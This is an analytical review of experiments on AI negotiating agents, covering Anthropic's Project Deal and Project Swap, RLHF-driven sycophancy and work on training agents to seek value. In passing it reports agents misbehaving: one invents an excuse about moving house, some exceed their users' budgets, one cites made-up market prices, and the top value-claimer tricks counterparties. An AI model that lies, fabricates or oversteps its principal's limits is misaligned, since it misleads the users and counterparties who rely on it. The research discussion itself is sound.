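The price differences are large for this market, where the mean sale price was $20.05 and the median was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several agents bid the price up to $65. When Haiku sold the same ruby, it asked $40 and a buyer bargained the price down to $35.

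Anthropic also reports an average price of $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku, compared with $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. Part of that $5.55 gap probably comes from differences in what was sold, since buyers represented by Haiku paid only $2.45 more when the item was the same. Even the same-item estimates may be somewhat too high, because the agents chose which deals to pursue, and Anthropic notes that Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities as well as at haggling.

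The extra deals are harder to interpret than the prices, because two more deals are worth having only if they were good ones. One agent bought its user exactly the same snowboard he already owned. Claude had guessed his taste accurately, as Anthropic remarks, but his liking the snowboard didn't mean he wanted a second one. The agent could have avoided the mistake by asking whether he already had a snowboard.

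### When the user asks for a hard bargain

Some participants told Claude in the interview to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Others wanted the opposite. One explained that he was trading with colleagues, wanted them to think of him as nice, and hoped to help people take up new hobbies.

Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. These sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and could easily have been chance. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining paid $0.56 more than other buyers, which could also be chance.

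These results are weaker evidence than they look, because an experiment this small can easily miss a real effect. Aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell an item, close to the 6.6-point advantage of having Opus instead of Haiku. With a *p*-value of 0.43, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from an 8-point decrease to an 18-point increase. For aggressive buyers, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from paying about $3 less to paying about $4.50 more, so the data can't rule out that asking for a hard bargain saved a buyer as much as having the better model did. The participants also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for a hard bargain may have sold different things from their colleagues.

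Project Swap is better evidence on this question, because Anthropic assigned the instructions itself and repeated the trading many times. It too found that the model mattered more than the instructions. But Anthropic acknowledges that its result in Project Deal is somewhat at odds with a 2025 study by the economists Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that how people prompt their agents affects how well the agents perform. One possible explanation is that "be aggressive" is a vague instruction. A user who tells the agent which price to open with, or when to walk away, gives it something more definite to act on.

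The agents could follow instructions. A participant called Rowan asked his agent to write like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so in every listing and offer. Another participant told her agent to buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose ping-pong balls.

These requests are why prices alone can't show whether an agent did what its user wanted. An agent that sold a lamp for $5 less than it could have got may have done exactly what the man who wanted to seem nice asked, but it would have failed the colleague who wanted to lowball. Anthropic calls the outcomes of people with Opus "objectively better", which is fair as a statement about prices, but it didn't score how well each agent followed its user's wishes.

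### Why satisfied users may still be losing money

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06, both close to the midpoint of 4. An average near 4 can mean that nearly every deal looked fair, or that deals favouring one side balanced out deals favouring the other.

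The survey also asked participants to rank what they had bought and sold in each of the four markets, from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Tossing a coin 28 times would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model "didn't seem to notice" that they were worse off, but the survey supports a more cautious conclusion. More people preferred the Opus result than the Haiku one, and satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus. With only 28 people, the test would miss a real 70-to-30 preference about half the time. Users may have noticed the difference only faintly, and a larger survey might detect it.

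In another respect, the survey probably overstates what users can notice, because participants saw all four results before ranking them. Someone whose bike sold for $38 in one market could see that it had sold for $65 in another. An ordinary user sees only one result. A camera buyer with a $500 limit who pays $480 knows the price is within the limit but can't tell that the seller would have accepted $450.

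The 11 people who preferred their Haiku results weren't necessarily mistaken, since someone may care more about getting the right book than about saving $3. To find out whether they had overlooked a loss or valued something not reflected in the prices, Anthropic would have to compare each deal with how much the person had said beforehand the item was worth to them. Its interviews recorded some of the prices people would pay or accept.

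Satisfaction ratings therefore help reveal mistakes that users can see. Someone who ends up with two identical snowboards can tell that something has gone wrong, and a low rating would help a developer find the error. But users can't see a discount the agent failed to ask for, so a high rating is almost no evidence that the agent got a good price. People who rate transcripts for a score like MERIT have a similar problem if they don't know the lowest price the seller would accept. Researchers can measure lost surplus more directly by rerunning the same negotiation with a different agent, as Anthropic did.

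Users may also never learn what an agent said for them. In Project Deal, two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, and one agent falsely said it had been busy moving into a new home. The outing went ahead, and someone who hadn't read the messages couldn't have learned from it that the agent had made this up. Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person chatting online rather than keeping in mind that it was an agent.

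Overall, people liked the service. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such an agent. These answers suggest there may be a market for these agents, but they are very little evidence of whether the agents negotiate well, because users can see so little of the bargaining.

### Colleagues trading with colleagues

Both experiments used Anthropic employees, and those in Project Deal had volunteered. People who work at an AI company probably know better than most how to explain themselves to a model, so an agent that interviewed members of the public for five minutes might match their preferences on fewer than 61% of pairs. But someone buying a car or negotiating a salary would presumably spend longer than five minutes telling the agent what matters to them.

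The stakes were low, and Anthropic supplied the $100. Participants would also see each other at work the next day, which discourages hard bargaining and may be one reason aggressive instructions did so little. Anthropic says it didn't make the marketplace especially competitive or adversarial. Every agent was also a version of Claude. A cooperative manner might cost the user much more than 0.02 if Claude faced another company's model, or an agent that a business had spent months tuning to extract money.

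Anthropic sells the models it tested, so the finding that the more expensive model gets better deals suits it commercially, although the finding that customers with the cheaper one may lose out without noticing is less flattering. It has published the data and full regression results for Project Deal, so others can check the calculations, but they can't easily check how the interviews or the survey went. The participants, like the researchers, all worked for Anthropic.

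### How hard to press and when to ask

Since those experiments, Anthropic has reportedly turned to law firms for advice. Press accounts of the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026), published on October 18, say the company wants to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a fair outcome. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. The agents the company has in mind would haggle over purchases, settle disputes with customer service departments and seek better salary offers.

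According to The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, a Russian summary of the report, Anthropic is studying how persistent agents should be, when they should ask the user for confirmation and how far they should trust other agents. Realtid adds that Anthropic wants them to be suspicious of other agents without becoming "paranoid". One idea is for the user to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's assignment and the rules it must follow.

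A signed document could settle what the agent has authority to do, such as spend up to $500 on a buyer's behalf, and perhaps whether it may bluff. The agent could still break the rules, as some buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiments did by exceeding their budgets. A document written before the negotiation also can't cover preferences the user never thought to mention. The snowboard's owner probably wouldn't have written that he didn't want another one.

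Checking with the user can fill such gaps, but every question takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Whether to ask depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong and how much a mistake would cost. Suppose an agent believes its user would prefer one camera to another, and such beliefs are right 61% of the time, as in Project Swap. If the wrong choice would cost the user $50, the expected loss from not asking is 39% of that, or $19.50, and most people would accept a short interruption to avoid it. If the mistake would cost only $2, the expected loss is $0.78 and the agent should probably just decide. A fixed rule of always or never asking would therefore either interrupt users over trivial purchases or let the agent make large commitments, such as signing a lease, on a guess.

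How hard an agent should press for its user is a more difficult question, because the user's interest can conflict with fairness to the other side. Ruthless agents had only a small advantage in Project Swap, which suggests that users would give up little by having considerate ones, at least when colleagues trade books. Users could lose much more when negotiating a salary or a rental contract, and they may reasonably expect a say in whether to accept that loss.

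People with better agents might also take money from people with worse ones, as happened on a small scale in the mixed markets. According to Realtid, Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School told the Financial Times that powerful agents could bring negotiating expertise to people who have never been able to afford a representative. But she said the gap in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

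According to Realtid's account of the Project Swap report, Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with human representatives, who are bound by rules. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need a similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. A developer could test bargaining skill once for each model, but would have to test understanding for each user. A short version of the book exercise might be enough to test understanding, with the user ranking a few items and the agent trying to predict the order before it starts negotiating.

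## Does training teach models to prefer agreement to value?

A popular explanation for agents that give too much away is that their training taught them to be agreeable. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that the dispositions that make an assistant pleasant can make it a poor delegate. People want a chatbot to be accommodating when they ask it for help, but they lose money if it is just as accommodating to a car dealer when it negotiates for them.

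The explanation is a chain of five claims, and each of them could be wrong:

1. People who rate a chatbot's replies favour the ones that agree with them.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and it learns to score agreeable replies higher.
3. The developer trains the chatbot to earn high scores, which makes it more agreeable.
4. The chatbot treats a counterparty in a negotiation as it would treat a user.
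5. It therefore concedes earlier, or by more, than it needs to.

Developers call this use of ratings reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). There is good evidence that RLHF can make models agree too readily with their users. There is much less evidence that it makes them agree too readily with counterparties as well, or that this costs principals money.

### How raters make a model agreeable

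Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the person it is talking to at the expense of accuracy or its task. Early studies looked for it in ordinary conversations. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined ratings that Anthropic had collected. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's beliefs, and training on predicted ratings sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering.

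Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that most of the earlier evidence is observational. They work out mathematically when biased ratings should change a model's behaviour. In an idealised version of RLHF, training changes the probability of each possible reply like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to" and is used here because the new probabilities must add up to 1. β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards.

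Suppose a user says something false, the original model agrees in 30% of its replies, and the reward model scores every agreeing reply one point higher than every correcting one. Training raises the rate of agreement to 54% with β at 1, and to 76% with β at 2. If the original model agreed only 1% of the time, the rate would rise to 3% with β at 1, so a model that almost always corrects the user before training has some protection.

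Training can make agreement more common even if the reward model doesn't favour it on average. When training optimises strongly for reward, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can be enough. In experiments, Itai Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement higher, and that this changed the trained model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

The same formula would make concessions more common if reward models scored concessions higher, but it isn't obvious that they do. Someone who rates a negotiation for the buyer would presumably want the buyer to hold out, and the survey behind MERIT suggests that people judging for the buyer like lower prices. (A score can also favour signing by design, as MERIT does by giving an impasse zero.)

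### From the user to the other side

If raters don't reward concessions directly, training would teach models to concede only if the habit of pleasing users spread to counterparties. The way researchers build negotiating agents makes this plausible. In the code excerpts that Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) print in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, the agent gets its principal's instructions once, at the start. The counterparty's messages then arrive in the slot that normally holds the user's messages. A model that has learned to please whoever writes in that slot might try to please the counterparty.

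Most of the evidence on sycophancy between models comes from debates, in which several models discuss a question and try to agree on the right answer. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) reports that sycophancy makes these groups agree before they have found the answer, and that they end up less accurate than a single model. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) examined cases in which a model gave up a correct answer after reading the others' answers. A prompt that rewarded being right over agreeing didn't appear to reduce these switches. Either the tendency to agree is too strong for a prompt to overcome, or something else causes the switches.

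Changing one's mind in a debate can also be reasonable, since another model's answer is evidence about the truth. A counterparty's demand for a higher price is much weaker evidence that the price should be higher, so a model that gives way in debates won't necessarily give way when bargaining. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) also criticises the earlier debate studies for not separating the effect of what the other models wrote from the effect of the prompt's layout.

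The kind of agreeableness that training produces also matters. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compared a model's internal activity in its default state with its activity during three kinds of sycophancy: warm accommodation, agreement for social reasons, and yielding to avoid conflict. The default state was closest to conflict avoidance. If this carries over to negotiation, an agent should concede more to a stubborn counterparty than to a charming one. That fits less well with the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who suspected that warm messages had led to excess concessions.

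Albayaydh and Zhao (August 2026) explicitly connect sycophancy to bargaining. In their experiment, two agents divide 100 units each of two goods, A and B. Agent 1 gets two points for each unit of A and one for each unit of B, and Agent 2 gets the reverse. The researchers ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two Llama models, which Meta makes openly available. When the agents simply talked it over, their deals achieved about 75% of the largest possible combined score with one model and 76% with the other.

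Albayaydh and Zhao name premature concession as one of the failures behind such results and suggest sycophancy as a possible cause. But they don't report how often agents conceded prematurely, and their main measure can't detect it:

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total | Share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes the good it values more | 200 | 200 | 400 | 100% |
| They split both goods evenly | 150 | 150 | 300 | 75% |
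| Agent 1 gives up everything | 0 | 300 | 300 | 75% |

An even split and a complete surrender get the same score. The transcripts the researchers describe suggest mostly even splits, in which both sides miss a better deal, rather than surrenders that benefit one side. The researchers call sycophancy a hypothesis that their experiments don't test, and say it would take a separate study to distinguish it from an ordinary reasoning error.

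### Imitation and payoff

The idea that training can make a negotiator too agreeable predates today's chat assistants. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues had models divide books, hats and balls that were worth different amounts to each side. A model trained to imitate human dialogue compromised more readily than one trained to maximise its payoff. Neither was trained with raters or a reward model. Learning to predict what people say next teaches a model when they usually accept, but doesn't penalise it for accepting a bad deal.

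SocialRL, a training method that Hua and colleagues published in August 2026, comes closest to a modern version of this comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, for six kinds of negotiation. Some versions learned by imitating recorded negotiations, and others by reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent only for its principal's final payoff.

One of the six is CaSiNo, a game in which two campers divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. A package is worth five points to a camper who ranks that item first, four if they rank it second and three if they rank it last. The reward rises fastest around a benchmark, the most points a camper can get from an efficient deal in which neither camper would prefer the other's packages. If the campers have opposite priorities, the benchmark is 23 of the 36 points. The agent therefore gains most by turning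 a poor deal into a fair one.

| Version of the model | Over-conceding games | Messages with polite wording | Messages with firm wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.3% | 16% | 1% |
| After imitation | 29.4% | 10% | 4% |
| After training on the payoff | 13.6% | 59% | 11% |

In one example, the original model asked for all three food packages and reduced its demand to one after a single refusal. The version trained on the payoff insisted on at least two and conceded mainly on the goods worth least to it.

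The rise to 29.4% is the best evidence so far that a training objective can make a modern model concede too much, but it is only one result from one small model. Hua and colleagues do not report the number of games or the threshold at which a game counts as over-conceding. If they ran 150 games per version, as in some of their other tests, the rise after imitation would probably not be chance, but the fall from 17.3% to 13.6% easily could be. In a separate comparison, imitation raised the average score in CaSiNo from 0.454 to 0.492 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the same imitation-trained model produced both results, it conceded too much in more games but still scored slightly higher on average.

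More importantly, the comparison can't isolate the effect of human ratings. The starting model was already a finished assistant, so all three versions carried any effects of its RLHF. The starting model's 17.3% could come from human ratings, earlier training or a lack of skill. The recordings that the model imitated also apparently came from a stronger language model rather than from people, so this experiment differs from the one in 2017.

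Imitation had the opposite effect in a game based on Craigslist listings, where the buyer has a target price and the seller has a listing price. Hua and colleagues place each of the buyer's offers on this scale:

position = (offer − target) ÷ (listing price − target)

On a scale where 0 is the buyer's target price, 1 is the full listing price and negative numbers are below the target, the original model's opening offer averaged 0.04. Imitation lowered the average to −1.21, and further training on the payoff lowered it to −1.48. In one negotiation over an item listed at $275, with a target of $209, the original model opened at $209 and paid $275. After both stages of training, the model opened at $150, refused $250 and paid $190.

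Training on the payoff alone didn't work in this game because the original model so rarely tried a low opening that the reward had almost nothing to reinforce. The model first needed examples to copy. This looks more like a missing skill than a preference for agreement. Imitation also cut the share of messages that gave away the buyer's target from 52.7% to 1.0%. But the model also learned to cite market prices, some of which it made up.

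Training an agent to get more value doesn't always make it agree less often. In the books, hats and balls game, the imitation-trained model failed to reach a deal 4.5% of the time and the payoff-trained model only 0.5%. In a game about scheduling meetings, the share of games that ended with a meeting fell from 92% to 74% after training, but the share that were worth nothing to the principal also fell, from 63% to 35%. The 92% and 63% figures come from a version of the agent that Hua and colleagues had trained on a different game. In both games, the agent trained for value was better at choosing which deals to accept.

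A result in the same paper counts against a strong form of the hypothesis. In its marketplace game, GPT-5.5 kept 98.5% of the bargaining zone as a buyer, with impasses counted as zero. GPT-5.2 kept 72.7%, and the original small model kept 17.4%. OpenAI presumably trained both GPT models partly on human preferences. If so, that training doesn't prevent an assistant from driving a very hard bargain, at least over a single price.

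### The same model before and after

To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers would have to compare how a model bargains before and after that training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Eilam Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) comes closest. It covers 120 pairs of openly available models. Each pair has a base model, trained only to predict text, and an "aligned" model from the same developer, which has usually also learned from example replies and human preferences. (Itai Shapira, of the sycophancy paper, is a different person.)

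The researchers gave each model the history of a game between a person and a language model, instead of having it negotiate, and recorded the probability it assigned to the person accepting the current offer. They then correlated these probabilities with what people did. The base model did better in 75 of 79 valid comparisons in a game about dividing money, and in 25 of 26 in a price negotiation.

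The pattern was different in the first round of a game, when the aligned model did better in 61 of 93 comparisons about dividing money and 39 of 72 about prices. From the second round on, the base model did better in 82 of 86 and 56 of 57. Eilam Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment pulls models towards behaviour that people approve of and away from what people do once they have a history with someone, such as retaliating.

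This fits the first half of the hypothesis, since training on approval did change how the models expected a negotiation to unfold. It doesn't show that the aligned models were more inclined to accept. A model that put every probability 20 percentage points too high, or every one 20 points too low, would have the same correlation as a model that got them all right. Predicting someone else's choice is also different from choosing for a principal. Because most aligned models learned from both example replies and preferences, the comparison can't separate their effects.

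### Friendly agents and generous ones

Among the three versions compared in CaSiNo, the more polite a version was, the less often it conceded too much. Yet people often treat a polite agent as a weak one. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for example, lists excessive politeness among the biases that training on economic surplus corrects.

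The largest source of evidence on an agent's manner is a competition run by researchers at MIT. People wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and every agent negotiated against every other. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 120,000 of these negotiations, over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The version published in 2026 covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

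All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from their prompts, not their training. Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for how much it emphasised warmth (a friendly and sympathetic manner) and dominance. Warmer agents reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, which had several terms to trade, they also earned more points for their own side overall because they had fewer impasses. When they reached a deal, they earned fewer points than colder agents, while dominant agents earned more.

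Warm agents may average less per deal partly because they reach low-value deals where cold agents reach none, and the average leaves out impasses. Suppose a warm agent and a cold agent each earn 60 points from an easy-going counterparty. Against a stubborn one, the warm agent gets a deal worth 30 and the cold agent reaches an impasse. The warm agent then averages 45 points per deal and the cold agent 60, although the warm agent did no worse against either counterparty. Vaccaro and colleagues' results don't show how much of the gap arises this way.

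The competition also didn't assign warmth at random. People who write warm prompts may also write more carefully, or may tell the agent to compromise. But the agent with the best overall result suggests that an agent can be warm without compromising much. Its prompt made it analyse its own goals, its price limits and the counterparty's likely priorities before it started. It ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed and in the 97th for how the other agents felt about the negotiation. The agent that claimed the most value tricked its counterparties into revealing their positions, and it ranked in the bottom 4% for how they felt.

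A friendly tone is therefore poor evidence that training has taught an agent to put agreement ahead of value. Over-concession would be better evidence.

### Other reasons to give value away

Agents could also do badly for reasons that have nothing to do with agreeableness. Each explanation predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Agreeable training | Agents give way when they meet resistance, even with clear instructions and full information |
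| Inferences that don't guide offers | Agents know what the other side wants but don't use it, and are sometimes too stubborn as well as too soft |
| Anchoring | The final terms follow the first number, whoever names it |
| Vague instructions | Clear goals and limits remove most of the loss |
| Missing knowledge of the user | Agents do well by their own ranking and badly by the user's |

Hua and colleagues' results support the idea that agents fail to use what they infer. Their original model correctly identified the counterparty's preferences 62% of the time but predicted its next move only about 54% of the time. Among the trained versions, those that predicted the next move better also got better results, while knowing the preferences made little difference. Similarly, the car sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' study knew what buyers wanted but charged nothing for it.

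The researchers also trained the small model to imitate negotiations by GPT-5.2. One version copied only GPT-5.2's moves. The other also copied its written guesses about what the counterparty wanted and would do next. The average score over four games rose from 0.454 to 0.500 with the moves alone and to 0.546 with the guesses added. Neither version was rewarded for value, so better reasoning about the counterparty was apparently enough to recover some of the value the model had been losing. Telling the untrained model to write down such guesses lowered its score to 0.353.

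Some of the original model's mistakes made agreement less likely. In the books, hats and balls game, it sometimes repeated almost the same proposal until the counterparty walked away. A model that prioritized agreement above all would have changed its offer.

Anchoring can explain losses that begin with the opening offer. In the marketplace game, the original model opened at 95.6% of its limit on average. For the camera with a $500 limit, that would be $478, leaving almost no room to bargain. After training on the payoff, it opened at 36.1%, or about $181. But anchoring can't explain the losses in the books, hats and balls game, where the model's first proposals were often reasonable and it gave in after a rejection. In one case, hats and balls were worth five points each to the model and books were worth nothing. When the counterparty resisted, the model agreed to take a single book. A model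 trained to be agreeable would be expected to give in like this, although a small model could also have lost track of what the items were worth.

Vague instructions probably account for some of the even splits in Albayaydh and Zhao's experiment. The researchers told the agents to negotiate a division that both sides would find acceptable, and an even split does that. When they gave the agents a formal set of moves and message types instead, the stronger Llama model went from 76% to 84% of the best possible total, while the weaker one stayed at about 75%. The MIT competition also shows that one model can bargain very differently under different prompts. But clear instructions don't always work. Some buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment went over their budgets despite instructions not to, and requests for hard bargaining made little difference in Anthropic's marketplaces.

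Some failures happen because agents don't know enough about their users. This was the main problem in Project Swap, where agents traded well for books that their users didn't necessarily want. It can't explain over-concession in CaSiNo or the car negotiations, because those agents had their principal's exact priorities in the prompt. With real users, though, the two problems could make each other worse. An agent that isn't sure what a camera is worth to its user has no firm limit, so even a slight tendency to agree could lead it to accept a price the user would have refused.

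## What happens when models are trained or prompted to seek value?

The simplest way to make an agent seek value is to put a formula for value in its prompt. Oh and colleagues did this with MERIT, the score they had fitted to people's choices between negotiations. In the buyer's prompt, they presented the formula as a private reward, instructed the model to maximise it and stated that the highest possible reward is 3.

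The buyer can't apply the formula directly because two of its three parts depend on what the item cost the seller. So the prompt tells the model to guess that cost, as low as is realistic, and to update its estimates throughout the conversation. In one camera negotiation, Gemini 1.5 Pro reasoned that the seller had lowered the price a fair amount, so the cost was probably near $400 and a price of $450 would secure half the bargaining zone.

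A buyer who guesses too low a cost for the seller becomes more demanding. If the seller's cost is $400, paying $450 for the camera scores 2.20. A buyer who guesses $350 calculates a score of only 1.88 for the same deal and sees more room to push the price down. The prompt balances this with a warning not to let the deal fail.

### Better prices or more deals?

Oh and colleagues compared the MERIT prompt with an ordinary prompt and with OG-Narrator, which Tian Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024. In OG-Narrator, a program raises the buyer's offer in equal steps from 50% of the budget to 100%, and the language model writes the messages that go with the offers. With a $500 budget and six offers, the buyer would offer $250, $300, $350, $400, $450 and $500.

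The table gives MERIT scores for six buyers facing DeepSeek-v3.2 as the seller.

| Buyer | One product: ordinary | One product: schedule | One product: MERIT prompt | Several: ordinary | Several: schedule | Several: MERIT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.849 | 1.423 | 2.027 | 1.950 | 1.536 | 2.095 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.870 | 2.116 | 1.995 | 1.856 | 1.346 | 2.035 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 1.675 | 0.333 | 1.875 | 1.628 | 0.957 | 1.872 |
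| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.457 | 1.856 | 1.778 | 1.560 | 1.368 | 1.890 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.318 | 0.098 | 1.391 | 1.268 | 0.934 | 1.431 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.325 | 0.154 | 1.413 | 0.986 | 0.545 | 1.410 |

The MERIT prompt beat the ordinary prompt for every model. In the single-product markets, however, the fixed schedule beat the MERIT prompt for Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. With the schedule, Gemini 3 Flash closed only 76.7% of its negotiations and Sonnet 4.5 closed even fewer, but each scored about 2.8 per completed deal, roughly what a buyer would score for paying $415 for the $400 camera.

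With the same schedule, gpt-oss-120b closed only 4.9% of its single-product negotiations. Oh and colleagues attribute this to the seller's impatience. Early offers on the schedule can be far below the seller's cost, as the first three are in the camera example, and the seller, DeepSeek-v3.2, often walks away. That explains why the schedule loses deals, but not why the buyers' results differ so much, since all six faced the same seller with the same schedule. Those differences probably come from what the buyers wrote, or from when they chose to accept or quit.

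The raw figures for three of these buyers in the single-product markets make it possible to separate cheaper deals from more frequent ones.

| Buyer | Method | Deal rate | Average price of completed deals | Gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Ordinary | 99.6% | $278.60 | $22.50 |
| GPT-5.1 | Schedule | 50.4% | $184.70 | $25.10 |
| GPT-5.1 | MERIT prompt | 99.1% | $270.10 | $30.70 |
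| DeepSeek-v3.2 | Ordinary | 100% | $286.70 | $14.40 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | Schedule | 12.2% | $176.30 | $6.30 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | MERIT prompt | 99.8% | $276.90 | $24.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ordinary | 99.8% | $295.00 | $6.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Schedule | 67.1% | $218.00 | $40.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MERIT prompt | 99.8% | $281.50 | $19.60 |

The MERIT prompt left these deal rates almost unchanged but lowered the average price by $8.50 to $13.50, so the improvement came from better prices. GPT-5.1 now kept about 40% of the bargaining zone, DeepSeek-v3.2 about 31% and Sonnet 4.5 about 25%, all still less than an even split.

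The average prices make the fixed schedule look more effective than it was. GPT-5.1's average price fell by $94, more than the average bargaining zone of about $77, so haggling can't explain the whole drop. The buyer's budget averaged about $234 in the deals GPT-5.1 completed on the schedule, compared with about $301 across all the products. Negotiations over expensive items must have failed more often, which lowered the average price of the completed deals.

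Gain per attempt avoids this problem, and by that measure Sonnet 4.5 earned twice as much with the schedule as with the MERIT prompt. A buyer who can easily find another seller might prefer the schedule despite losing a third of the deals, but one who needs the camera by Friday probably wouldn't.

With older models, the MERIT prompt worked mostly by preventing impasses. In the single-product markets, Gemini 1.5 Pro's deal rate rose from 76.0% to 99.8% and its score rose from 1.354 to 1.841, but its score per completed deal rose only from 1.78 to 1.84. GPT-4o-mini also closed more deals, but its deals were slightly worse on average.

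### When the prompt contains the test

The MERIT prompt contains the formula that Oh and colleagues use to grade the result, so a higher score might only show that the model followed the formula. This isn't a serious problem when only one product is for sale, because MERIT ranks completed deals in the same order as price does, and the three buyers in the table did save money. It is a bigger problem with several products, because the prompt then also states that getting the item the buyer originally wanted will raise its reward, and the published prices and gains cover only single-product markets.

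Oh and colleagues also had Gemma 3 27B judge pairs of transcripts in which GPT-4o was the buyer. It preferred the MERIT-guided negotiation to the fixed-schedule one about 85% of the time, and to the ordinary one roughly 70% to 83% of the time, depending on the market. But the older buyers closed only 42.6% of their single-product negotiations on the fixed schedule, so the judge may often have been comparing a purchase with an impasse. A preference for the purchase in such a pair is weak evidence of better bargaining.

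A prompt without the formula provides better evidence. Oh and colleagues showed Gemini some MERIT-guided dialogues and asked it to write instructions that would produce similar reasoning. The resulting prompt instructs the buyer to consider the seller's likely cost, how flexible the seller seems, and how the next offer will affect the seller.

| Buyer and market | Ordinary prompt | With the formula | With questions about the seller |
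|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one product | 1.120 | 1.606 | 1.636 |
| GPT-4o, several products | 1.045 | 1.563 | 1.572 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one product | 1.708 | 1.760 | 1.832 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, several products | 1.638 | 1.768 | 1.774 |

The prompt without the formula scored slightly higher in all four cases, so the improvement probably doesn't come only from showing the model its own test. It also doesn't seem to depend on a formula fitted to human preferences. Prompting the model to think about the seller may be enough, although similar instructions made the small untrained model in Hua and colleagues' study negotiate worse.

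GPT-4o was the buyer in ten dialogues. With the formula, 25.6% of the sentences in its private reasoning were about the seller's costs, profits or next move, compared with 2.1% with the ordinary prompt.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The formula raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's single-product score by only 0.05 in this test, but by 0.49 in the main comparison. Most of that difference comes from the model's unstable score with the ordinary prompt.

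### Training on dialogues people preferred

Oh and colleagues also fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on dialogues that people in their survey had preferred. The model learned to predict the buyer's next reasoning, message and move from the conversation so far. The researchers removed the seller's private thoughts from the training data, since a real buyer wouldn't see them.

| Method | One product: score | One product: deal rate | Several: score | Several: deal rate |
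|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.325 | 89.3% | 0.986 | 65.3% |
| MERIT prompt | 1.413 | 91.3% | 1.410 | 86.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 1.332 | 89.6% | 1.459 | 93.1% |

Fine-tuning made almost no difference with one product. With several products, it raised the score by nearly half, but close to 90% of that gain came from completing more deals. The score per completed deal rose only from 1.51 to 1.57. Still, the model improved in markets it hadn't trained on and against a seller from an unfamiliar model family, which suggests it did more than memorise a few exchanges.

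GPT and Gemini models produced the negotiation strategies and people only chose between finished dialogues, although Oh and colleagues describe the result as evidence for human negotiation strategies. Fine-tuning on people's choices can teach a model which machine-written negotiations they prefer, but not a tactic that no model in the collection used.

### Paying a model for the deals it gets

Reinforcement learning lets a model discover tactics by trial and error. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, from April 2026, applies it without any human ratings. The reward is the buyer's share of the bargaining zone:

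reward = (budget − price) ÷ |budget − cost|

When the budget is above the seller's cost, this reward is the same as consumer surplus (CS) in MERIT. Paying the full budget earns 0, the same as an impasse, so there is no equivalent of MERIT's bonus for reaching a deal. If the budget is below the seller's cost, every possible deal earns −1, the lowest reward allowed, so the buyer does best by walking away. The buyer also gets −1 for offering more than its budget or replying in the wrong format. The reward is "verifiable" because software can calculate it from the outcome without the judgment of a person or another model.

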